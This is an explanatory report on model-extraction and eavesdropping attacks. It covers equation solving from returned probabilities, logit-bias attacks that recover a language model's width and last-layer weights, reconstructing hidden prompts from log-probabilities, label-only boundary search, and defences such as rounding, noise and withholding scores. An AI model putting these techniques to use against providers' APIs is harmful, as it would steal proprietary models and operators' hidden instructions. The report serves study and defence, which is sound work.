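# Eavesdropping and model extraction against neural networks and support vector machines: which stages of the pipeline leak

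## The pipeline, its entry and exit points, and what can be learned from it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example emails into spam and legitimate mail. To build one, programmers collect examples, label each one with its class, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Parameters are expensive to obtain, and many owners keep them on a server and sell only the answers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on stealing models and preventing such theft, names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies that sell these pay-per-query services.

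An outsider can learn about a model running on a server by sending it chosen inputs and studying the responses, or by picking up signals that the machine gives off while it runs, such as the size of network packets or the power that a chip draws. How much leaks depends on which stages between input and answer the outsider has access to. This report is concerned with secrecy, and not with two other topics in machine learning security, poisoning (corrupting the training data) and evasion (crafting an input that the model gets wrong).

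### One email, from inbox to label

Take a very small spam filter. An email arrives as raw input: text, headers, links. A piece of code, the feature extractor, reduces it to two numbers. The first, x₁, is the number of links per hundred words, and the second, x₂, is the number of years for which the recipient has known the sender. The classifier proper then computes a score,

2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5,

and turns it into a label by its sign: spam if positive, legitimate if negative. An email with one link per hundred words from a contact of one year has the features (1, 1) and the score 1.5, so it goes to the junk folder. The same email from a contact of four years scores −1.5 and gets through.

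The filter computes sign(w·x + b), with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0.5, where w·x means multiplying the matching entries of w and x and adding the results. The label flips at the decision boundary, the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5. Real filters use thousands of features, but this one is small enough to attack by hand. The formula accepts any two numbers, including negative ones, so an outsider who can feed features straight to the classifier can choose any pair.

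All of this filter's parameters are in the classifier, because the feature extractor is fixed code. Most modern image models, such as convolutional neural networks, learn their own features, so some of their weights belong to the feature extractor. Labels enter the filter only during training, when people mark old emails as spam or legitimate and the learning algorithm adjusts w and b to reduce the disagreement between the filter's output and those labels. Once the filter is in use, its parameters stay fixed and it outputs labels, which is why its answers alone can be enough to train a copy.

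The filter accepts outside data at two points, training and prediction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how commercial platforms provide a separate interface for each. Customers send records to a training API to build a custom model, and send new inputs to a prediction API, which returns answers.

Data may leave the pipeline at more points than its designer planned. The recipient of an email can tell its label from whether it lands in the junk folder, and may also receive the score. If the feature extractor runs on a phone and the classifier on a server, the features cross a network. If a company ships the whole filter as an app, the app contains the parameters. Any machine that does the arithmetic also takes time, draws current and emits radiation.

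### Neural networks

A neural network computes many weighted sums like the spam filter's single one, arranged in layers. A layer takes a vector x and computes Wx + b, where the matrix W has a row of weights for each neuron and b holds each neuron's bias. It then applies a simple non-linear function to every result. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A single neuron with the spam filter's weights would output 1.5 for the email at (1, 1) and 0 for the one at (1, 4).

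Without the ReLU, extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. With it, a network with one hidden layer computes

z = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The result is piecewise linear. In any given direction, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches between zero and a positive value, which creates a crease in the function.

The last layer has one output per class. These raw outputs z₁, z₂, … are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

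pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is the class with the largest value. "Scores" means either logits or probabilities. With two classes, a single score is enough. The two-class version of softmax would turn the filter's score of 1.5 into a spam probability of about 0.82.

### Support vector machines

Many lines may separate two classes of training records. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, chose the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the classes. They labelled the classes y = +1 and y = −1 and looked for the shortest w that satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training record xᵢ. The strip is 2/|w| wide, so the shortest w gives the widest strip. The records on the edges of the strip, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Deleting any other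 record and retraining leaves the boundary unchanged.

The spam filter could have come about in this way from just two training emails, a spam message at (1, 1.5) and a legitimate one at (0.2, 1.9). For these w·x + b equals exactly +1 and −1, so each lies on an edge, and the strip is 2/√5, or about 0.89, wide. One can also build the weights out of the two emails:

2.5 · (1, 1.5) − 2.5 · (0.2, 1.9) = (2, −1).

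Cortes and Vapnik showed that w always has this form, a sum of training records with coefficients aᵢyᵢ, where aᵢ is above zero only for support vectors. To classify a new input x, the machine therefore needs only the dot products xᵢ·x. A user may replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, a kernel K, which gives the general support vector machine:

f(x) = sign(Σ aᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b).

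With K(xᵢ, x) = xᵢ·x, this reduces to the linear case, sign(w·x + b). The polynomial kernel (xᵢ·x + 1)^d gives a curved boundary of degree d. A radial basis function kernel, exp(−γ|xᵢ − x|²), falls off with the distance between x and each support vector. Either kernel is equivalent to drawing a flat boundary in a space with far more dimensions, but avoids computing in that space directly. Direct computation would be impractical because, for a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 on 200 inputs, Cortes and Vapnik estimate that the space has about a billion dimensions.

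Often no boundary of the chosen kind separates the classes. Cortes and Vapnik then allow records to lie inside the strip or on the wrong side of it, and penalize these violations with a weight set by a constant C. These records also become support vectors.

The choice of kernel matters a good deal for secrecy. An owner can reduce a linear machine to w and b and discard the rest. A machine with a radial basis function kernel generally has no such short form, so its file contains the support vectors, which are training records stored in full. There may be few of them, and Cortes and Vapnik report that on a real task they can make up as little as 3% of the training set.

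### Access to the file and access to the answers

Someone who has a model's file can read the parameters without having to extract them, which security researchers call white-box access. Attackers can sometimes get this access without stealing the file. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK*, an early survey of attacks on machine learning, that companies compress models and install them on smartphones, where reverse engineering may expose the internals. An outsider with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. Oliynyk and colleagues use "grey box" for everything in between, such as when an attacker knows how many layers a network has but none of its weights.

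The target model is the model that someone is trying to learn about, and a query is one input sent to it, together with the answer. Some services that offer black-box access return scores for every class, while others return only the predicted class. Returning only the class is called label-only access, or the hard-label setting among cryptographers.

Model extraction means recovering a target's parameters or behaviour, usually through queries. Eavesdropping means learning from the signals that a model or its traffic gives off in use. The two can overlap, because extraction is a goal and eavesdropping is a method. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a case in which Batina and colleagues measured electromagnetic emissions from a network that reads handwritten digits and recovered its weights with an average error of 0.0025. Each can also happen without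 the other. Someone can extract a model by training a copy on purchased answers, or eavesdrop by guessing from packet sizes what a user submitted.

### What there is to find out

Oliynyk and colleagues divide what an attacker can steal from a model into exact properties (parameters, training settings, architecture) and approximate behaviour. In *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) also count the training data and the feature set as confidential. Users' inputs to the running system belong on the list too, since an eavesdropper may want them rather than the model.

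| Secret | Meaning | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | the numbers that training sets | 2, −1 and 0.5 |
| Behaviour | the answer to every possible input | the side of the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5 on which an email falls |
| Hyperparameters | choices made before training, including a network's architecture | the constant C |
| Preprocessing | the route from raw input to features | links per hundred words, years of acquaintance |
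| Training records | the examples and their labels | old emails that recipients sorted |
| Users' inputs | what people submit in use | today's emails |

Different parameters can produce the same behaviour. A filter with w = (4, −2) and b = 1 labels every email as the original does. Swapping two hidden neurons in a neural network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change its outputs. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on attacks that disturb a network's computation, therefore distinguishes exact extraction (same architecture, same weights) from functionally equivalent extraction (same output for every input), and notes that exact extraction is impossible by queries alone for many types of network. A functionally equivalent copy would be enough for most of a thief's purposes.

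The training records do not fully determine a neural network, because training starts from random weights and two runs can produce different networks. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) mentions a study in which the attacker had all the training data and hyperparameters, yet the best copy agreed with the target on only 93.4% of inputs. A support vector machine's optimal decision function, however, is unique, so anyone with the same records, kernel and C can train the same machine again.

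Hyperparameters can leak from the model file. Training stops where the slope of the objective (the training error plus a penalty on large weights) is zero. In an attack described by Oliynyk and colleagues, Wang and Gong set that slope to zero at the known parameters and solved for the one unknown, the strength of the penalty. The attack works on both support vector machines and neural networks, but the attacker must have the parameters first.

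### Fidelity and accuracy

There are two ways to grade a copy. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the true answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. For a target f, a copy g and inputs x with true labels y:

accuracy = Pr[g(x) = y]
fidelity = Pr[g(x) = f(x)]

Suppose the spam filter labels ten emails and gets eight right. Copy A gives the same ten answers, including the two mistakes, so its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity is 100%. Copy B also gets eight right, but its two mistakes are on emails the filter labeled correctly. It therefore disagrees with the filter on four emails, which gives it 80% accuracy and 60% fidelity. A copy that labeled all ten emails correctly would have 100% accuracy and 80% fidelity.

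Whether accuracy or fidelity matters depends on what the copy is for. Somebody who wants free spam filtering cares about accuracy. Somebody who wants to find out privately which emails will get past a particular filter needs a copy that makes the same mistakes, and so cares about fidelity. Both measures also depend on the test inputs, because a copy may match the target on ordinary email and diverge on strange input. Only a functionally equivalent copy has 100% fidelity on every input.

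Jagielski and colleagues distinguished accuracy from fidelity in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. They could not compare their own attack with that of Batina and colleagues, because the latter had reported only that the extracted network was about as accurate as the original. The terminology can also confuse readers, since Oliynyk and colleagues found five other names for fidelity in the literature, including "extraction accuracy".

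### How researchers and practitioners draw the weak points

Papernot and colleagues described the attack surface of a machine learning system as a data pipeline with four steps: collect the input, process it digitally, run the model, and pass the output to a person or system that acts on it. In a car, a camera image becomes pixels, the model returns "stop sign", and the car brakes. In an intrusion detector, network events become flows, the model flags an attack, and the system filters later traffic from the attack's source address.

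The survey's table of attacks on running systems separates attackers who can set the model's input directly from those who can reach the model only through the steps before it. For the second group, it lists ways to cause errors but none to steal a model or its data. In 2016, hidden preprocessing therefore seemed to be something of a barrier to theft, or at least nobody in the survey had tried to get past it for that purpose.

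This map's definition of confidentiality covers the model and the training data but not users' inputs. The map also treats secrecy during training as ordinary access control, a question of who can log in to the machine. That is reasonable when one owner trains on one server. But when several parties train a shared model and send one another updates, somebody can read each update, so training also has an exit point. The later list by Xiong and colleagues covers the pipeline phase by phase, from data collection to retraining, and includes "model stealing" only at the trained model.

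*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews of about 40 minutes each with 15 people who build machine learning systems at European organisations with fewer than 200 employees. The interviewees sketched their own pipelines on a digital whiteboard, marked where security problems could start, and then responded to descriptions of known attacks. Twelve drew parts that the researchers had not expected, such as data capture or a database. The interviewees tended to mark the model, the input and the deployment environment, meaning the machines and interfaces through which the model reaches its users.

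Some interviewees clearly understood model extraction. One marked both ends of his pipeline and worried about a customer who might "ask a lot of questions to the API". Another, who reported no background in security, described somebody who submits 100,000 images, collects the results and trains a model on them. But one third of the interviewees did not mention attacks specific to machine learning until the interviewers asked.

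Many interviewees also confused the two kinds of access. When the researchers tagged the transcripts by threat, six of the seven "code breach" tags appeared together with "model stealing". Eleven people mentioned data breaches, and three mentioned membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's answers whether a given record was in the training set. One interviewee thought that even membership inference would require breaking into the company's computers.

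A sample of 15 people at small firms cannot show how common the confusion is, and two multinationals declined to take part. The confusion still matters in practice, because passwords and encryption do not stop a paying customer from recording a model's outputs. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned some defence, and all thirteen named a conventional one of this kind.

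## Scores returned by the classifier

Suppose that the owner of the spam filter sells access to it, and that each answer includes the probability p that the email is spam. The filter computes p by squeezing its score w·x + b into the range from 0 to 1, and anyone can reverse that step:

w·x + b = log(p / (1 − p)).

A customer knows x because she chose it, and p because the service sent it to her. Each query therefore gives her a linear equation in which only the weights and the bias are unknown. The filter has three unknowns in total, so three queries are enough to find them.

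| Query | p | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w = (2, −1), and the customer has the whole filter. Researchers call this equation solving. A model with d features has d + 1 parameters, so extracting it takes d + 1 queries, as long as none of the equations follows from the others. The customer can choose all her queries in advance and send them in one batch. The queries can also be ordinary messages. For example, (0, 1) is a message without links from somebody the recipient has known for a year. Extracting the filter would still take three queries if the owner had trained it on ten million emails.

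Logistic regression turns a weighted sum, w·x + b, into a probability. A linear support vector machine computes a sum of the same form but normally outputs only its sign. If a service returned the sum itself, the customer could solve for w and b directly, without first using a logarithm to recover the sum from a probability.

### Small models, copied whole

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested equation solving in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). At the time, the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned probabilities to many decimal places. The researchers trained logistic regressions on public and synthetic data sets, as stand-ins for confidential ones, and then attacked these models. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each copy gave the same label as its target on every input they tried, and the probabilities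 differed by less than a billionth. Google's minimum price was then 50 cents per 1,000 queries, so a typical extraction would have cost about two cents. The researchers also trained a model of handwritten digits in their own Amazon account, with part of Amazon's preprocessing switched off, and extracted it with 650 queries in 70 seconds for seven cents.

With more than two classes, each class i has its own weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ, and the softmax mixes all of them into every probability. The equations for the individual probabilities are therefore nonlinear. The ratio of two probabilities still gives a linear one,

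log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ),

but it contains only differences between classes. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no probability, so a customer cannot learn the weights themselves, and she doesn't need them to copy the behaviour. Tramèr and colleagues did not use the ratios. They guessed a set of parameters, compared the resulting probabilities with the target's, and let an optimiser adjust the guess to shrink the mismatch. This is ordinary training, with the target's probabilities in place of labels. Softmax models took 260 queries on average, and the copies again matched their targets on every input tested.

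The same procedure works on a network with one hidden layer. Ratios don't help much, because the hidden layer's weights are inside a non-linear function. The optimiser may also get stuck on imperfect parameters that no small adjustment improves. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters, which sorted census records into five classes.

| Queries | Fidelity on test records | Fidelity on random inputs |
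|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The smallest query budget is half the number of network parameters, but each query returns five probabilities, so there are still more equations than unknowns. With few queries, the copy is clearly better on real records than on random inputs. Solving the equations took under four minutes on a laptop for each budget.

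The best copy took five queries per parameter. At that rate, copying a network with seven billion parameters would take 35 billion queries, and the optimiser would face a much harder problem. Cryptanalysts have better methods for a network's inner layers, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that those do not carry over to commercial language models either. The attack in that paper targets only the last layer.

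### The last layer of a language model

A language model is a classifier too. It reads a text, the prompt, and chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, so the tokens are its classes. There may be 100,000 of them. The body of the network turns the prompt into a hidden state h, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and the last layer multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits:

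z = Wh.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of one number, with W = (2, −1, 3). Hidden states of 1, 0.5 and −2 give the logits (2, −1, 3), (1, −0.5, 1.5) and (−4, 2, −6). These points all lie on one line, although three logits could in principle form any point in three-dimensional space. Someone who sees only the logits can conclude that the hidden state has one number, and can work out W, up to a scale factor, from the direction of the line.

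A real model's logit vectors lie in a space with as many dimensions as the hidden state has numbers. This number is called the model's width. Once an attacker has collected that many independent logit vectors, every further one is a combination of those she has. To find the width, Carlini and colleagues stack the vectors into a matrix and run a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each one a size. Without rounding errors, the number of sizes above zero would equal the width. Rounding errors keep the rest slightly above zero, so they count the sizes before the sharpest drop.

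The directions reveal the last layer's weight matrix W multiplied by an unknown square matrix G. More queries don't remove G, because a model with last layer WG and hidden state G⁻¹h gives the same logits as one with last layer W and hidden state h. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models whose widths they could check, and found the width to within one dimension for five of them. The exception was the small version of GPT-2, for which they found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

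No commercial service they knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities (log-probabilities), and let customers add a number of their choice, a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Customers use the bias to ban or favour particular words. An attacker can use it to push four tokens of her choice into the top five, next to the token R that would have won anyway. If B is the bias and y are the returned log-probabilities, then for each of the four tokens

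zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

because the softmax subtracts the same normalising term from both logits, and it cancels. Every query thus reveals four more logits relative to R.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of the company's models in early 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
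| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For the estimates in the last column, the researchers calculated what it would cost to extract the weights but did not extract them. An attacker who has the last layer of a language model is still far from having the whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extract the one before it. Still, queries to a commercial language model had revealed some of its actual weights.

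Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of the model's width. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. Because designers favour powers of two, they guessed that the true width was 4,096. They attributed the excess to faulty outputs, since about 500 corrupted vectors would add about 500 false dimensions. They then guessed that the model uses about seven billion parameters at a time, as most known models of that width do. The singular values were measured, but both guesses rely on common design practice, and OpenAI has not published a figure to check them against.

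After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

### What interfaces still reveal

Two papers describe current interfaces differently. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers have withdrawn logit bias and return the log-probability of only the chosen token. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) report in *What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, that many leading services expose 20 log-probabilities per token. The two papers probably refer to different providers.

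Ellis and colleagues estimated the width even through the stricter interface, which has no logit bias and shows a customer a token's log-probability only when the model chooses that token. They therefore looked for prompts with no sensible continuation, using characters such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, so that the model's choices would spread over much of the vocabulary. They sent each prompt many times, kept the tokens that appeared under all the remaining prompts, and analysed the resulting matrix much as Carlini and colleagues had.

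On 32 open models, the estimate was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. Adding the delay before the first token of each answer also gave estimates of the number of layers and parameters, with errors of around 53% for models above three billion parameters. The attack does not recover any weights, and it needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. Even at a hypothetical ten cents per million tokens, that would cost $20,000 for a rough estimate of a figure that Carlini and colleagues had found exactly for $800 or less. So the restrictions seem to have worked fairly well, though some information still leaks.

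Scores can also reveal the input. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed three vision-language models images of simple objects and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear classifiers to guess other facts about the image from the models' highest logits. The logits for "yes" and "no" revealed little except what affects the answer, such as how blurred the image was. With more logits, the classifiers could reliably identify the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and could to some degree tell what else was in the image. This is a risk wherever someone can see the scores but not the input, for instance in a log of a system's outputs.

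*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a language model's final hidden state can be determined, up to a linear transformation, from as many log-probabilities as the state has dimensions, measured against a reference token. A few thousand scores can therefore contain all the information that the last layer received. The paper's method uses them to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions that an operator places before a user's text.

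### Rounding and truncating

Returning fewer decimals makes the extracted model less accurate. If the spam filter rounds its probabilities to two places, the three queries return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. Solving the equations gives w = (1.95, −0.98) and b = 0.49, so the recovered boundary is x₂ = 1.99x₁ + 0.50, close to the true boundary x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5. Rounding to one decimal place makes the recovered boundary less accurate, at x₂ = 2.21x₁ + 0.50, but the thief can reduce the error with more queries.

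An attacker can reduce the effect of rounding by choosing queries near the decision boundary, where the returned probability p is close to 0.5. A small error δ in p shifts the recovered logit by about δ / (p(1 − p)). Rounding p to two decimal places can change it by up to 0.005, which shifts the logit by up to about 0.02 when p is 0.5 and about 0.5 when p is 0.99.

Tramèr and colleagues found similar results on their softmax models. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect equation solving, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Exact attacks on a network's inner layers are more fragile because they depend on tiny differences between outputs. Even so, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) rejects limited precision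 as a general defence, because such attacks are also possible with access to labels alone.

Most honest users would barely notice if the scores lost their fifth decimal. Rounding to two decimals, however, is a problem for anyone who works with rare events. A bank that ranks payments by their probability of fraud would see both 0.001 and 0.004 as 0.00, although the second is four times the first.

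Another option is to truncate the list and return only the highest score. With two classes this hides nothing, since the other probability is 1 − p. With five classes each query returns one number instead of five, so the thief has to send more of them. For a language model with logit bias, truncation turns out to be surprisingly weak. Carlini and colleagues considered an interface that returns one log-probability, that of the top token, and allows no bias except −1. Lowering a token t by 1 makes every other token slightly more likely. If the top token's log-probability moves from y to y′, then t had the probability

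p_t = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e).

If token t had a probability of 10%, for example, the probability of a top token at 40% would rise to about 43%. Rare tokens change it very little, so the method is imprecise. It recovered about 6 bits of each logit, compared with 23 for the attack on the top five tokens.

### Adding noise

A provider can also add random noise to the scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) shows that a change meant to hide a language model's width has to vary with the prompt, because adding the same vector to every answer preserves the drop in the singular values that reveals the width. The paper also reports that sorted Gaussian noise containing none of the original logits still revealed the width of Mistral-7B, an open model. This is probably because the noise was sorted in the same order as the logits, and that order carries information.

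Carlini and colleagues suggest misleading the attacker about the model's width instead. They added extra columns to the last layer of the small GPT-2 and fed them random numbers, which made the model appear 1,024 wide rather than 768 but had little effect on the predictions honest users received.

Adding noise to the scores also makes them less useful for training a copy. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a provider choose how much accuracy to give up, then computes the noise that produces this loss. It measures the noise relative to the typical gap between a model's two highest logits, which makes the setting comparable across models. On more than thirty combinations of model and data set, calibrating each model separately brought accuracy to within about 1% of the chosen level, and copies trained on the noisy scores were generally worse by a similar amount.

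An attacker can try to average the noise away. If the spam filter's owner adds noise of typical size 0.5 to each score, one query at (0, 0) gives b with an error of about 0.5, and averaging 100 such queries reduces the error to about 0.05. The owner can prevent this by making the noise depend on the input, so that the same email always gets the same wrong score. But the attacker can still send 100 different emails and fit one formula to all the scores, because the scores all depend on the same three parameters. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the effort needed to recover the clean scores of one input, but leave the effort needed to extract a whole model as an open problem.

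Beyond the mildest settings, the noise changes labels as well as scores, so honest users get wrong answers. Wang and colleagues would therefore apply it only to accounts that the provider already suspects. They see an advantage in giving these accounts worse service instead of cutting them off, since the provider can then flag accounts more freely. But more honest customers would then come under suspicion, and they might not notice the wrong answers, which still look plausible.

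Other defences try to identify suspicious queries. Zhao and colleagues describe some that return false answers to unusual inputs, on the assumption that only attackers send them. That may hamper an attacker who trains a copy on unrelated images, but equation solving works just as well with ordinary emails.

### Withholding scores

A language model that returns no scores still leaks information about its logits if it accepts logit bias. The attacker raises one token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the original top token's. By searching for many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues recovered logits to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per logit.

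In exact arithmetic, this gives only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to all of them changes neither the winner nor the probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered that constant too. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. In the common 32-bit format, the spacing is 2⁻¹⁹ just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ just above.

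In one example, two tokens have logits of (30, 28) in the first case and (29.875, 27.875) in the second. The gap between the logits is the same in both cases, so the probabilities are the same. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and slightly more than 4 to the second's. In the first case, both sums round to 32, and the first token wins if the system breaks ties in its favour. In the second case, the sums are below 32, where representable numbers are closer together, so the small excess isn't rounded away and the second token wins.

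Chen and Gong can determine two logits exactly with at most 52 such queries, provided that the system always picks the top token and computes the same scores each time. They also extracted the complete output layer of a small model from its token choices alone, again up to an unknown matrix G. As a fix, they propose subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias. In their tests, this hid the number common to all the logits without changing the tokens chosen, so it has almost no effect on users, but the differences between logits still leak.

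Removing logit bias altogether is a much stronger defense, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way around it in 2024. But customers would lose a tool for steering text and forcing it into a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a provider could compromise by replacing numerical biases with a list of banned tokens, or by refusing to combine biases and log-probabilities in one query. The second option would make their attack about ten times as expensive.

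Finlayson and colleagues argue against closing the leak. The space that a model's logits occupy works as a signature, which customers can use to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model or is reselling someone else's. They think this benefits the public more than keeping the model's width secret benefits the provider.

An ordinary classifier that withholds scores returns only labels. This would make the spam filter less convenient for its users. Someone who never wants to lose a legitimate email could no longer junk only the messages scoring above 0.95, and a company could not send the doubtful ones to a person. Withholding scores prevents extraction by equation solving, which needs them. However, Tramèr and colleagues could still copy their linear models from labels alone, using about 2,050 queries on average instead of 41.

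## Extracting a support vector machine from its answers

A support vector machine normally returns only the sign of its sum, so its owner withholds scores by default. A customer can still learn from the sign which side of the decision boundary her input lies on. If the machine is linear, the boundary is a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions, and a few points on it determine the rest.

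### Searching for the boundary

Suppose the spam filter returns only "spam" or "legitimate". A customer first looks for two inputs with different labels. The filter labels (−1, 0) legitimate and (1, 0) spam, so the boundary crosses the x₁ axis somewhere between them. She queries the midpoint, (0, 0), and gets "spam", so the crossing is in the left half. She then queries (−0.5, 0) and gets "legitimate", so the crossing is between −0.5 and 0. Each query halves the interval. Starting from a length of 2, she needs 11 queries to get below 0.001, which locates the crossing near x₁ = −0.25. Another 11 queries between (0, −1) and (0, 1) locate the crossing on the x₂ axis, near x₂ = 0.5.

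The score is zero on the boundary, so the crossings give two equations:

−0.25w₁ + b = 0
0.5w₂ + b = 0

Therefore, w₁ = 4b and w₂ = −2b. Dividing the formula by b gives the filter's boundary, 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0, or x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5. The label at (0, 0) is spam, so b is positive and spam lies below the line.

The same customer needed three queries with scores, but without them she needs 22, plus four for the endpoints. Only ten more queries per search would locate the crossing about a thousand times more precisely. The total depends mostly on the number of features, and a filter with 1,000 features would take about 11,000 queries at the same precision.

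She can't recover b itself, however many queries she makes, because doubling the weights and the bias, for instance, changes no label. If she only wants to predict labels, she can pick any scale. But in a logistic regression the scale determines the probabilities, and doubling it would raise the spam probability of the email at (1, 1) from 0.82 to 0.95. In a support vector machine the scale determines the width of the empty strip, and doubling it would shrink the strip from 0.89 to 0.45. She therefore can't tell from the labels how close the training records came to the boundary.

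### Any linear classifier

The two axes were convenient because the labels happened to change along both. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives a procedure that works for any linear classifier with continuous features, provided the attacker starts with one input of each class.

Say she has a spam message at (1, 1) and a legitimate one at (0, 4). She changes the spam message's features to those of the legitimate one, one at a time, until the label flips. Here the first change, setting x₁ to 0, flips the label. So x₁ must have a nonzero weight, and the weight must be positive because the message with more links is spam. She then repeatedly halves the interval between (0, 1) and (1, 1) until she reaches the boundary at (0.25, 1).

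The scale is arbitrary, so she can set w₁ = 1. She then lowers x₁ by one unit from the boundary, to (−0.75, 1), where the score is exactly −1. From there she changes x₂ until the label flips at x₂ = −1. This step of −2 raised the score by 1, so w₂ is −0.5. The bias is then 0.25, and she has the original filter divided by two. With more features, she returns to the same point for each one, takes larger and larger steps until the label flips, and then finds the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval. If very long steps in both directions fail to flip the label, she treats the weight as zero.

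Lowd and Meek were interested in spammers, who want a filter's weights so they can find the smallest change that gets a message through. Many spam filters of the time only checked whether a word appeared in a message, so each feature was either 0 or 1 and there was no interval to halve. For such filters, Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

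Suppose a filter flags a message when the weights of its words add up to more than 8. Three words weigh 3, 5 and 9, and a fourth weighs 0.5. The fourth word changes the result only in a message whose other words add up to exactly 8, as 3 and 5 do. If the limit were 7, no combination of the other words would reach it exactly, so the fourth word would never change the result. With thousands of words, the attacker may have to try an enormous number of combinations to find one where a given word changes the result.

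This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't protect the filter from spammers. Lowd and Meek also gave an efficient method that, without the weights, finds a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changed words.

### Choosing better queries

Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries the Lowd and Meek attack needed against logistic regressions that returned only labels. A linear support vector machine would have looked the same to the attacker, since both kinds of model then return the sign of w·x + b. The attack took about 2,050 queries on average, or roughly 50 per parameter, and 5,650 at most. At Google's minimum price at the time, withholding scores would have raised the cost of extracting a typical model from two cents to a dollar.

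They also tried a method they call adaptive retraining. The attacker sends a first batch of random inputs and trains a copy on the answers. She then picks new inputs near the copy's boundary, sends those to the target, retrains the copy on everything collected, and repeats this for several rounds. She can find the copy's boundary without querying the target, because she owns the copy. Inputs near that boundary are also the most informative. By contrast, an email from a stranger with 50 links per hundred words is spam under almost any filter she might be considering, so she would learn almost nothing from its label.

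With 827 queries on average, adaptive retraining produced copies that agreed with their targets on over 99% of inputs. It did better than the Lowd and Meek attack when queries were scarce, and worse once there were enough to search along every feature. The search is therefore better for finding the exact boundary, but an attacker who can accept a few errors per thousand inputs, or even ten, can use adaptive retraining with less than half as many queries.

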